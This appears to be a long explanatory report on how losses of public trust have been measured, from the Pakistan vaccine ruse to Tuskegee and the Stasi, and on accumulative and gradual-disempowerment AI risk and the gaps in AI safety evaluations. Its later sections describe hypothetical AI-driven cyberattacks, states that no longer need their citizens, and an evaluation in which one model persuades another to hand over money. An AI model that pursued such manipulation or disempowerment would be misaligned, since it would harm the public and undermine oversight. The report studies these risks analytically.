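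Researchers who use losing candidates' concessions as a proxy for trust in elections could be misled if a party withheld money from candidates who refused to concede. More candidates would concede, but their supporters might trust the count no more than before. In that case, the researchers would record an improvement that hadn't happened. They could guard against this by also tracking something the party doesn't reward, such as how many of its supporters volunteer to help run the next election.

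## Have past losses of trust been traced to later outcomes?

Researchers have linked several past losses of trust to later behaviour, and in two cases to illness or death. They used ordinary outcome measures, such as vaccination records and death rates, and compared places or groups that had more reason to lose trust with those that had less. The results vary in quality, and later researchers have challenged some of the best-known ones.

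### A sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA wanted proof that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from the children inside. *The Guardian* revealed the ruse that July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban, who had long called vaccination a plot to sterilise Muslims, could now cite a real case to support their claim that vaccinators were spies.

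Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children born before and after the news, in districts where Islamist parties had won many votes in 2008 and districts where they had won few. Parents in the first group of districts were more likely to hear the Taliban's message and to believe it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaccination falls from 40% to 35% where Islamist parties are strong and rises from 50% to 53% where they are weak. The estimated effect is

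(35 − 40) − (53 − 50) = −8 points

If the two groups of districts have equal populations, the national rate falls only from 45% to 44%, so an official watching the national figure would probably not notice anything.

The data came from a government household survey covering 18,795 children up to two years old in 115 districts. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's vaccination card. For each additional standard deviation of support for Islamist parties, the share of children with a first dose of polio vaccine fell by 5.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of 42%. Vaccination rates for measles and for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus (a combined vaccine) fell by about as much. Vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th percentile.

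Several details suggest that parents had lost trust, not that vaccines had become harder to get. Vaccination drives did not become rarer in the districts with strong Islamist support. The fall was about 3 points larger for girls, who were the main subject of the sterilisation rumour. Parents in these districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal medical worker.

The evidence on disease is weaker. Each standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with 0.83 more polio cases per district per year, which nearly doubled the average. But the only years of data after the news were 2011 and 2014, and a wave of attacks on vaccinators began in July 2012. The attacks could have raised the number of polio cases in 2014 even if parents' trust had not changed. They are less likely to have affected the vaccination results, which cover children born before the attacks began.

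It is also unclear how much of the damage was due to the CIA's ruse and how much to Taliban propaganda. Vaccination fell most where people got their news from clerics and relatives instead of the mainstream media, which had covered the ruse widely. This suggests that the propaganda mattered more than news of the ruse, but the survey of news habits took place in 2013, when the scandal could already have changed them.

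Difference-in-differences compares changes in two groups of districts, so it also misses any loss of trust that both groups share through spillover. The national loss in Pakistan could therefore have been larger than the study implies.

### The Tuskegee study

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated even after an effective treatment became available. Most of the men believed they were receiving treatment. The study ended when the press exposed it.

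In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) investigated whether Black men outside the Tuskegee syphilis study avoided doctors after news of it broke in 1972. They expected the news to matter most to men who resembled the study's victims and lived near them, so they compared older Black men with white men and with Black women, before and after 1972, at different distances from Tuskegee.

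In health surveys from 1969 to 1977, the chance that a Black man aged 45 to 74 had seen a doctor in the past year fell, relative to white men, by 4 percentage points for every 1,000 kilometres closer he lived to Tuskegee. The drop began around the time the Tuskegee study was disclosed. In death records from 1968 to 1987, deaths from chronic diseases among older Black men rose a little later, by roughly 7% to 11% for every 1,000 kilometres closer. Alsan and Wanamaker calculate that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, which would account for about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

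Alsan and Wanamaker ran many checks. Visits to dentists did not fall, and Black women near Tuskegee did not start avoiding doctors. A less reassuring check replaced Tuskegee with the centre of each other state in turn. About 8% of these places showed an effect on doctor visits at least as large, so by the usual 5% standard the result could be luck. That check is harsh, though, because places close to Tuskegee should show nearly the same pattern as Tuskegee itself. Alsan and Wanamaker also left Los Angeles and San Francisco out of the distance analysis because distance did not seem to predict the effect there. They got similar results when they included both cities and replaced distance with the share of local Black migrants who had come from Alabama.

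In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, Robert Kaestner (2024) concludes from a reanalysis that there is no credible evidence that the scandal raised Black men's mortality. Kaestner finds that Alsan and Wanamaker, who reported such an effect, relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, but accepts that the scandal could plausibly have created mistrust.

The 1.5-year figure is the least secure part of the study, even without Kaestner's objections. The data show how the gap between Black and white men changed with distance, and converting that into years of life requires an assumption about men who lived far away. Fewer steps separate the news from doctor visits, so that finding is easier to believe, but it depends on the same comparison by distance.

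Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2022) report in *Lasting Impact of the Tuskegee Study* that, half a century after the scandal broke in 1972, the racial gap in COVID-19 vaccination closed more slowly in counties nearer Tuskegee. This is weak evidence that the scandal was responsible, because nobody can compare COVID-19 vaccination before and after 1972, and counties near Tuskegee differ from distant ones in politics, income and access to clinics.

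By O'Neill's standard, Black men had good reason to distrust the Public Health Service. Their distrust harmed them if it also led them to avoid local doctors who would have treated them well. Death rates can't show how many local doctors deserved trust, and some Black patients may have been right to avoid them.

### Mistrust that outlasts its cause

In the 1980s more than one in a hundred East Germans informed for the Stasi, the secret police. Most kept their normal jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares counties with many informers to counties with few. The Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already rebellious or suspicious, so the paper concentrates on neighbouring counties on either side of an administrative border, where the number of informers differed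 partly because different regional offices were in charge.

After Germany reunified in 1990, people in counties that the Stasi had watched more heavily trusted strangers and institutions less than people in less-watched counties did. They also had lower incomes, higher unemployment and less self-employment. An East German who distrusted a colleague in 1985 might have been right, but the Stasi no longer existed when researchers measured the difference, so some of the mistrust had lasted longer than the reason for it.

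The study is better evidence that Stasi surveillance did lasting harm than that lost trust caused all of it. Its economic results don't show that mistrust made people poorer, because the Stasi could also block careers or drive ambitious people to leave, and either would lower a county's income without any change in trust.

Nunn and Wantchekon look much further back in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011). As the slave trade grew, people began to kidnap or trick neighbours, friends and even relatives and sell them into slavery. Nunn and Wantchekon combined records of slave shipments by ethnic group with a 2005 opinion survey. People whose ancestors' groups had lost more members to the trade had less trust in their neighbours, their own ethnic group and their local government.

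Groups that were already mistrustful might have sold more people, so mistrust could be the cause rather than the result. To deal with this, Nunn and Wantchekon used how far each group historically lived from the coast, since slave traders took more people from groups near ports. This works only if living near the coast did not lower trust in some other way. They adjusted for how far from the coast people live now, but groups near the coast also had more contact with colonial governments, which might have lowered trust too.

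Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. Deconinck and Verpoorten (2012), in *Narrow and scientific replication*, obtained identical results from the original data and confirmed them with a 2008 survey that added two countries. Zanella's (2025) replication, also called *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, reproduced the original results too, but some of the central ones did not appear in surveys after 2011. The entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, lists two successful replications but omits Zanella's study, so it makes the finding look more secure than it is.

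It would be strange if an effect lasted more than a century and then disappeared within a decade. Changes in the survey or chance in the original sample seem more likely explanations. But little is known about how such effects change over time. *Persistence a critical review* (2023), which examines studies of this kind, treats it as an open question whether long-lasting cultural differences usually fade, stay constant or grow.

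Trust may recover faster when somebody tries to restore it. In Pakistan, vaccination fell less among children born after mid-2012, about when vaccinators began carrying endorsements from religious scholars. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest the endorsements may have helped, but they cannot separate the effect of the endorsements from the effect of time passing.

### Trust and COVID-19 infections

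In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared infections across 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Countries where people trusted the government and one another more had fewer infections. If the relationship were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%. Indices of pandemic preparedness that experts had compiled beforehand had no meaningful relationship with infection rates.

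The study by Bollyky and colleagues covers far more people than the study of Pakistan, but it is weaker evidence. It compared countries that already had high trust with countries that already had low trust, rather than following a change in trust, and these countries differ in many other ways. Danes, for example, can usually stay at home when they are ill without losing income, which would reduce infections however much they trusted their neighbours. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. The Pakistan study compares each district with its own past, which removes the effect of anything about the district that stayed the same, such as its geography or long-standing poverty.

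The Lancet study also can't show what happens when trust falls. Even if trusting societies handle epidemics better, a country that loses a tenth of its trust in five years might keep the habits and institutions that trust helped to build.

| Study | Source of lost trust | Comparison | Later outcome | Delay | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann | CIA vaccine ruse, revealed 2011 | Birth dates, and districts by Islamist vote | Vaccination down 23–39% in the most exposed districts relative to the least | Months | News and propaganda hard to separate |
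| Alsan and Wanamaker | Tuskegee study, revealed 1972 | Race, sex, date and distance | 4 points fewer men seeing a doctor per 1,000 km | About a year for visits, longer for deaths | Kaestner disputes the effect on deaths |
| Lichter and colleagues | Stasi informers, until 1989 | Neighbouring counties across a border | Lower trust and income | Years to decades | Surveillance could lower income in other ways |
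| Nunn and Wantchekon | Slave trade | Ethnic groups by number enslaved | Lower trust | More than a century | Some results missing from later surveys |
| Bollyky and colleagues | None identified | Countries by level of trust | More infections where trust is low | Not measured | Countries differ in many other ways |

### What made the losses detectable

The studies of Pakistan and Tuskegee had four advantages. The bad news came out on a known date, so researchers could compare before and after. It affected some people more than others. The people affected regularly had to decide whether to see a doctor or vaccinate a child, and those decisions depended on trust. Records of those decisions, broken down by place, also went back to before the news broke.

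A known date helps but is not essential. The Stasi recruited informers for decades and the slave trade lasted for centuries, so researchers could not compare outcomes before and after a single date. They compared places instead, and had to work harder to show that the places had not differed from the start.

Any American could read about Tuskegee, and any Pakistani parent could hear about the CIA, so neither medical scandal had a completely unexposed group. Researchers instead compared people for whom the news meant more with people for whom it meant less. Near-universal use of AI wouldn't rule out a study of this kind, but the study would measure only the extra loss among the people most affected.

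These cases contradict the claim that outcome measures can never detect lost trust. But the evidence took years to appear. Parents in Pakistan changed their behaviour within months, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann published their estimate almost ten years later. For Tuskegee the gap was 44 years, although the survey and death records that Alsan and Wanamaker used ended in the 1970s and 1980s, long before anyone compared them in the right way.

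We also can't estimate from these cases how often a loss of trust has serious consequences. Researchers study famous scandals, and journals are more likely to publish a striking effect than a null result. Other scandals may have reduced trust in an institution without changing anybody's behaviour, and the literature would contain much less about them.

### Could researchers do the same for AI?

Long records exist for many of the relevant behaviours, including voting, vaccination and newspaper subscriptions. The other three conditions are harder to meet.

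AI-made video improved over several years, so there is no single day on which people learned that it could deceive them. A scandal would have a date. If an election office in one state were caught passing off an AI-made video as genuine, researchers could compare later turnout and postal voting there with those in other states. In both medical cases, the damage began when people learned that an institution had abused its position, so those cases are a better guide to Simon's worry about institutions' own use of AI than to the effects of large numbers of anonymous fakes.

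Which behaviour to examine is also less obvious. A medical scandal should affect visits to doctors, but doubts about video might affect voting, news reading, jury verdicts or nothing. Researchers would need to choose the behaviour before seeing the data.

National bans could create uneven exposure to AI. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI block ChatGPT there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block also rose. A ban can therefore provide a usable comparison, but this study measured programmers' output rather than trust. Four weeks is probably too short to change how much people trust the news, and many of the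 people most interested in AI would have kept using it.

Staggered launches create longer gaps in access than bans do. Meta brought its AI assistant to the European Union about a year and a half after its American debut. Researchers could compare trust in the news between countries that received such a tool early and those that received it late. But people can see fakes made with a tool even where they can't use it. During Italy's ban, Italians could still see a fake made in France. Bans and launches are therefore better suited to testing what happens when people get their information from chatbots than to testing how fakes affect trust.

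Comparing languages is a more promising way to study the effect of fakes on trust. AI tools generally produced convincing text and speech in English before they could do so in languages with few speakers, so the supply of good fakes grew at different times in different languages. Researchers could follow trust in each language community as the tools improved, ideally within one country, where everyone has the same government. The comparison would miss any loss of trust that came from hearing about English-language fakes. It could also mislead if a minority's trust was already changing for other reasons, such as a dispute over its schools.

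A single well-documented fake may offer the cleanest test. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary election. Turnout records show who votes, so a researcher with the list of numbers called could compare those people's turnout in later elections with that of similar voters who received no call. With 10,000 people in each group and a usual turnout of 70%, the minimum detectable effect would be

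(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 1.8 points

That is small enough to allow a useful comparison between people who received the call and people who didn't. But the call made national news, so the comparison would show only the effect of receiving it beyond that of hearing about it. The phone numbers also weren't chosen at random, so the researcher would have to check that both groups had voted at similar rates before 2024.

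## How could a loss of trust become catastrophic?

The losses of trust in Pakistan and the United States seem to have harmed people's health, but neither country collapsed. Some researchers think AI could do much worse damage if lost trust combined with other harms, because a weakened society might not recover from a shock it would once have survived.

### Two kinds of existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. This is a stricter standard than "catastrophic", which allows for eventual recovery. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event. In the best-known example, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. In an accumulative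 risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

In the second case, resilience (the ability to absorb a shock and recover) declines. Like Easton's reserve of support, it can shrink for years without changing any outcome.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and forged messages convincingly imitate people's friends. Governments monitor their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The collapse then happens in stages:

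1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts disrupt essential services and crash financial markets that AI had already destabilised.
3. Protests and riots break out.
4. People divided by years of disinformation don't cooperate, so governments struggle to restore order.
5. AI systems in health care and communications fail too.
6. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate with one another, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

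Trust matters most at the fourth stage, where a lack of it makes the blackouts harder to recover from, though it doesn't cause them. The scenario is a weak illustration of this because a simultaneous attack on three continents would devastate a healthy society too. Kasirzadeh argues that once systems are fragile enough, a "modest perturbation" could bring them down. A better illustration would use a shock that a society would fail to survive only if it lacked trust.

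Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers financial crises as a real example of accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so these shortfalls did little harm and didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, a shock could spread through the whole system. The example shows that resilience can decline unnoticed, but it differs from a loss of trust because governments could have measured cash reserves at any time, and there is no equivalent measure of trust.

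### When governments need their citizens less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and armies, and mostly obey the law voluntarily. If a government treats its citizens badly enough, it loses money and cooperation, and its soldiers may refuse orders.

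AI could weaken each of these constraints. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits. Automated police and weapons would not refuse orders out of conscience, and better surveillance could help the government stop protests before they grew. AI might also draft laws too complex for most people to understand. Elections could continue but have less influence on what the government did.

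Distrust currently costs governments revenue, which gives them a reason to regain citizens' trust. Suppose that citizens provide 80% of a government's revenue. If a scandal makes them pay 10% less, the government loses 8% of its revenue. If citizens provided only 20% and AI companies the rest, the same scandal would cost it 2%. The citizens would be just as angry, but the government would have less reason to win them back, so the loss of trust could become permanent.

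Trust could also stay high while citizens lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues think a heavily automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services, all of which could improve its scores in trust surveys. Yet the government would be less trustworthy, because it could stop serving its citizens with few consequences for itself. Their proposed measures of disempowerment therefore don't depend on opinion. They include AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation.

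The best evidence offered for this argument comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxes. According to the argument, such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and ignore everyone else. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil and because it still taxes its citizens heavily. AI revenue might likewise do less damage to an established democracy than to a new one.

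Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to make up for an economy that no longer needs workers could shift the problem instead of solving it. If the state supported people who had lost their jobs to AI, they would depend on it for their income, which would give the state power over them. This is an argument from incentives, and nobody has yet observed AI causing this kind of dependence.

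### Why averages can miss an approaching collapse

Trust indices mostly report averages, but two groups with almost the same average can behave very differently. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1. Those two bring in the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

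If a second person with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person at 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

Voters on the losing side of an election may also have thresholds, each willing to reject the result once enough others do. Polls could then show the same average willingness to reject the result before an election that ends calmly and before one that ends in mass refusal.

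The spread of thresholds can matter more than the average. Granovetter also considered a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About 4 people riot if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone does if it is 13, because the wider spread puts more people at the low end and they set off the rest. Polls should therefore report both the average view and how many people hold extreme views.

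A calm outcome is also weak evidence that a population is calm. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99, and a random crowd of 100 gathers. The crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody with a threshold of 0, and a 14% chance of containing exactly one person with a threshold of 0 and nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of such crowds would produce at most one rioter, although other crowds from the same city could produce large riots.

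Real people don't follow exact thresholds, and this makes large groups easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds in which people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time. They used an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the point at which Granovetter's crowd tips. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of crowds of 100 rioted almost in full. With a little randomness, all of them did, because somebody eventually acted at random to fill each gap in the thresholds. Outcomes became even more predictable in crowds of 1,000 but stayed erratic in groups of 10.

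One missing person is therefore unlikely to determine what a whole country does, and good data on the average and the spread could be informative. But randomness also caused riots in some groups that would otherwise have stayed calm.

Granovetter did not test the model on real crowds. Macy and Evtushenko note that other researchers have since used related models to study unexpected events such as the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which helped bring down East Germany's government. That government had a repressive secret police force, the Stasi, so its fall shows that a sudden collapse of support isn't always harmful.

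### Can lost confidence destroy a sound institution?

In theory, a bank can fail simply because people expect it to. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) modelled a bank that makes long-term investments but lets depositors withdraw early. As an invented example, suppose 100 people deposit $1 each. Each dollar invested becomes $2 if the bank waits, but only $1 if it sells early. The bank promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws early, and 25 people need to.

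If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $30. The other $70 grows to $140, so the 75 people who wait get about $1.87 each. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying 83 of them in full. A depositor who can wait should do so unless they expect more than two-thirds of depositors to withdraw. The bank's investments are the same either way, so nobody could tell from its accounts the day before whether there would be a run.

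Diamond and Dybvig show that government deposit insurance can prevent a bank run, because depositors no longer have to guess what other depositors will do. Paper ballots and public recounts could similarly give voters a reason to accept an election result whatever others believe. This works only for voters who trust the people doing the recount.

History suggests that runs seldom cause sound banks to fail. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) studied most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. Failing banks typically had rising losses and relied increasingly on expensive funding, so their public accounts made failure highly predictable. Runs were common before deposit insurance, but most banks that failed after one were already weak. *Bank Failures* (2026), a review of the evidence by the same economists, adds that so little money was recoverable from failed banks that most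 of those with runs were probably insolvent anyway. A summary by the Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, concludes that a run can trigger a failure but is seldom its root cause.

If other institutions are like banks, people will mostly abandon the ones that already deserve distrust. The best warning would then come from checking the institution itself, for instance by auditing how often an election office miscounts. The comparison is imperfect, because a depositor who abandons a sound bank can lose money, while a voter who rejects an honest count usually loses nothing.

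### Early-warning signals

Ecologists have looked for signs that a system is near a tipping point, where a small push causes a large and lasting change. A clear lake that suddenly turns murky is the usual example. Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach such a point, because the forces that return them to normal weaken.

Suppose that a minor scandal lowers trust in an election office by 10 points. In a resilient society, half of the remaining loss disappears each month, so after three months the loss is

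10 × 0.5³ ≈ 1.3 points

In a fragile society, only a tenth of it disappears each month, and the loss is still

10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3 points

New shocks would arrive before people had got over the old ones, so trust would also fluctuate about twice as much. In principle, researchers could spot this before a collapse, even without knowing exactly where the tipping point was.

Annual surveys are too infrequent to measure how long losses of trust persist. Even in the fragile society, only 28% of a loss would remain after a year, and researchers would need about a century of annual surveys to detect that reliably. They would instead need monthly polls, preferably with samples large enough that sampling error didn't hide the pattern.

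The method has a mixed record outside ecology. In 2014 Ingrid van de Leemput and colleagues found that people whose moods carried over more from one moment to the next were more likely to move into or out of depression. Later attempts to warn individual patients produced misses and false alarms. In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined American and European stock markets before major crashes and found no sign that the markets had been recovering more slowly from disturbances. Prices fluctuated more before the crashes, but the researchers cautioned that this signal can give false alarms. They suggested that large shocks had caused the crashes while the markets were still far from a tipping point.

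Studying only collapses can make the signals seem more reliable than they are. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that systems which collapse by chance can appear, in hindsight, to have shown warning signs. Researchers need to check how often the same pattern appears in systems that survive.

False alarms would be a serious problem in predicting rare events. If one country in 50 suffers a collapse of trust in the next decade, a signal that detects 80% of collapses but also goes off in 20% of stable countries would give, on average, 0.8 correct warnings and 9.8 false ones per 50 countries. Only about 8% of its warnings would be right.

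Some collapses might give no early-warning signal. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, almost anything that changes depositors' expectations can make them panic, and nothing has to slow down first. Kasirzadeh treats the search for such signals as an open question.

Vredenburgh suggests a more direct approach, based on the stress tests central banks use to estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. She thinks researchers still have to develop equivalent tests for social systems. An election office could start with a drill in which volunteers receive a fake message that polling day has moved. It could measure how long staff take to issue a correction and how many volunteers still believe the message a day later. This would test the ability to recover, which matters more to Kasirzadeh's argument than the level of trust does.

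### Reasons to doubt a gradual catastrophe

Countries have lived with low trust for a long time. Trust in the American federal government has been far below its 1958 level for decades. Greeks' trust in their government collapsed during the country's depression, but elections continued and defeated governments left office. This is strong evidence that low trust plus a severe shock is not enough to cause a collapse.

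But Greece also received large loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. Nobody could offer such help if every country were in crisis at once. Kasirzadeh similarly answers the objection that humanity has survived the fall of many past civilisations by arguing that modern societies are much more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local problem can become a global one. The pandemic is an imperfect example, though, because the world recovered from it.

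People can also adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that societies become more resilient as they get better at a three-step cycle of adaptation. However, people can't deliberately adapt to a harm they haven't noticed, and a diffuse harm may go unnoticed for years. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies took decades to learn to handle spam and online radicalisation, and that AI could produce new problems faster than people learn to handle old ones.

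How much time there is depends on what AI is used for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption lags decades behind invention in areas where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, and failures like this make organisations cautious. That caution should slow the automation of courts and armies that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it is much less likely to slow people who make deepfakes, since they don't have to prove that their product is safe.

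Visible harm might also provoke a response before things get too bad. Central banks adopted stress testing more widely after the 2008 financial crisis. Vredenburgh worries that while a system can still absorb shocks, its early failures look too minor to justify action. The first failure that alarms people might then be the one that brings the system down. In finance, the failure that alarmed people was severe but recoverable, and regulators had time to learn from it. Nobody has shown that a crisis of trust would be different.

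The most damaging objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that it specifies no thresholds. Kasirzadeh leaves locating them to other research and gives no dates for the stages of decline. If trust fell by 10 points and nothing happened, a supporter could always say that the threshold was lower. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, and replies that its complexity makes it more realistic and encourages better monitoring. But someone monitoring trust would still not know when to raise the alarm. To make the hypothesis testable, its supporters would have to name a shock, such as a two-day blackout, and predict how much longer a low-trust region would take to recover from it than a similar high-trust one.

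Building resilience makes sense even if the thresholds are unknown. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They see institutions as an important source of stability that needs serious reform. The article announces a new research organisation and its outlook, so it is not evidence that resilience measures work. It does show that people who doubt that AI will rapidly overturn society can still agree with Kasirzadeh about what to strengthen.

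### Which links have evidence?

For a loss of trust to contribute to an existential catastrophe in the way Kasirzadeh describes, several things have to happen in turn.

| Link | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI content, or talk about it, lowers trust | Experiments on media and news sources | Moderate, but most effects are small |
| The losses build up over years | No study that isolates AI | Conjecture |
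| People who lose trust behave differently | Vaccination in Pakistan | Good for medical scandals, untested for AI |
| Weakened institutions fail under a shock | Threshold models and financial crises | Plausible, though failed banks usually had real losses |
| Failures spread between countries | The 2008 crisis and the pandemic | Good |
| Society never recovers | None | Conjecture |

Small disagreements about each link add up to a large disagreement about the whole chain. Someone who gives each of the six links a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the whole chain at 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, while someone who gives each link 80% should get about 26%. We can't tell from the existing evidence which estimate is closer, mainly because nobody has measured whether the losses build up.

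A catastrophe in the weaker sense, one that a country could eventually recover from, doesn't require the last link in the chain. Breaking the chain also wouldn't rule out accumulative risk in general, because cyberattacks and mass unemployment could weaken a society that still trusted its institutions.

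## What do AI safety evaluations measure, and what do they miss?

Most AI safety evaluations test a model's outputs. Far fewer measure its effects on users, and hardly any measure its effects on society. A model could therefore pass every test that developers and regulators rely on to decide whether it is safe enough to release, and still reduce trust across a society.

### Three levels of evaluation

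*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides evaluations into three levels. Capability evaluations test the model and its outputs. Human interaction evaluations test what happens when people use it. Systemic impact evaluations look at effects on wider systems such as the economy, the environment and public institutions, including changes in trust in public media.

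| Level | A question it could ask about AI fakes | Share of evaluations, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will the model make a convincing fake of a politician? | 85.6% |
| Human interaction | Do viewers believe the fake, and do they doubt genuine videos afterwards? | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | Does the public rely less on genuine video than it otherwise would? | 5.3% |

A result at one level of evaluation doesn't establish the result at the next. A model may produce convincing fakes that hardly anyone sees, or clumsy ones that get enough press coverage to make people doubt genuine videos. Weidinger and colleagues also point out that an effect can be too small to detect in individual users and still matter across a population. Few trials could detect a fall of half a percentage point in the share of adults who trust elections, but in a country with 200 million adults, that would be a million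 people.

The percentages in the table come from Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), who collected every relevant evaluation they knew of up to October 2023. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* reports a total of more than 200, so by those percentages only about a dozen dealt with effects on society. Three-quarters tested text and none tested video, although video is central to worries about fake evidence.

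Those figures are three years old, but newer reviews suggest that evaluation still concentrates on outputs. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Of these, 170 tested only for known problems, for example by checking whether a fixed set of prompts produces insults, and two tested for unanticipated ones. Most (166) measured safety only as the share of answers that passed, so a rude remark and instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure. Such tests are poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of trust, which can happen without any single answer being unacceptable.

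Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of failure by how often people ask for that kind of content:

(1 − share of requests refused) × share of real queries

Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of test requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content. Yu and colleagues' formula gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, because people ask for sexual content far more often. (They report a lower figure for sexual content, but it doesn't match their formula.) The formula is an improvement because it connects a test score to what people encounter. But it still counts only bad answers, and trust could fall even if there were none.

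Developers publish little about their models' social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside groups, on seven topics such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers averaged 0.77 for detail and outside groups 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for each topic, while a developer scored 0 for any topic its report left out. But developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs also declined over time, which the method doesn't explain. An interviewee from one company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

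Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on society, including trust, from their review because these effects depend on how people use a model. So although the review was designed to find gaps, it can't show how large the gap is for these effects.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that when evaluations involve people, the participants mostly rate whether an answer is harmful, so researchers learn what they think of the answer but not how it affects them. Many tests also consist of a single question, and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) warns that such tests may not predict how a model behaves over a whole conversation.

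Some researchers study reliance, usually by checking whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) points out that one person may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, while another accepts it because it sounded confident. Both would pass the test, but only the first has placed trust intelligently, in O'Neill's sense. The second may accept the next confident answer even if it is wrong.

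### How safety rules treat persuasion and trust

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. The framework originally tracked four kinds of dangerous capability: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. OpenAI's tests of persuasion stayed close to the first level. In one, human graders compared a model's arguments with those of Reddit users, and in another, a model tried to persuade a second model to give it money.

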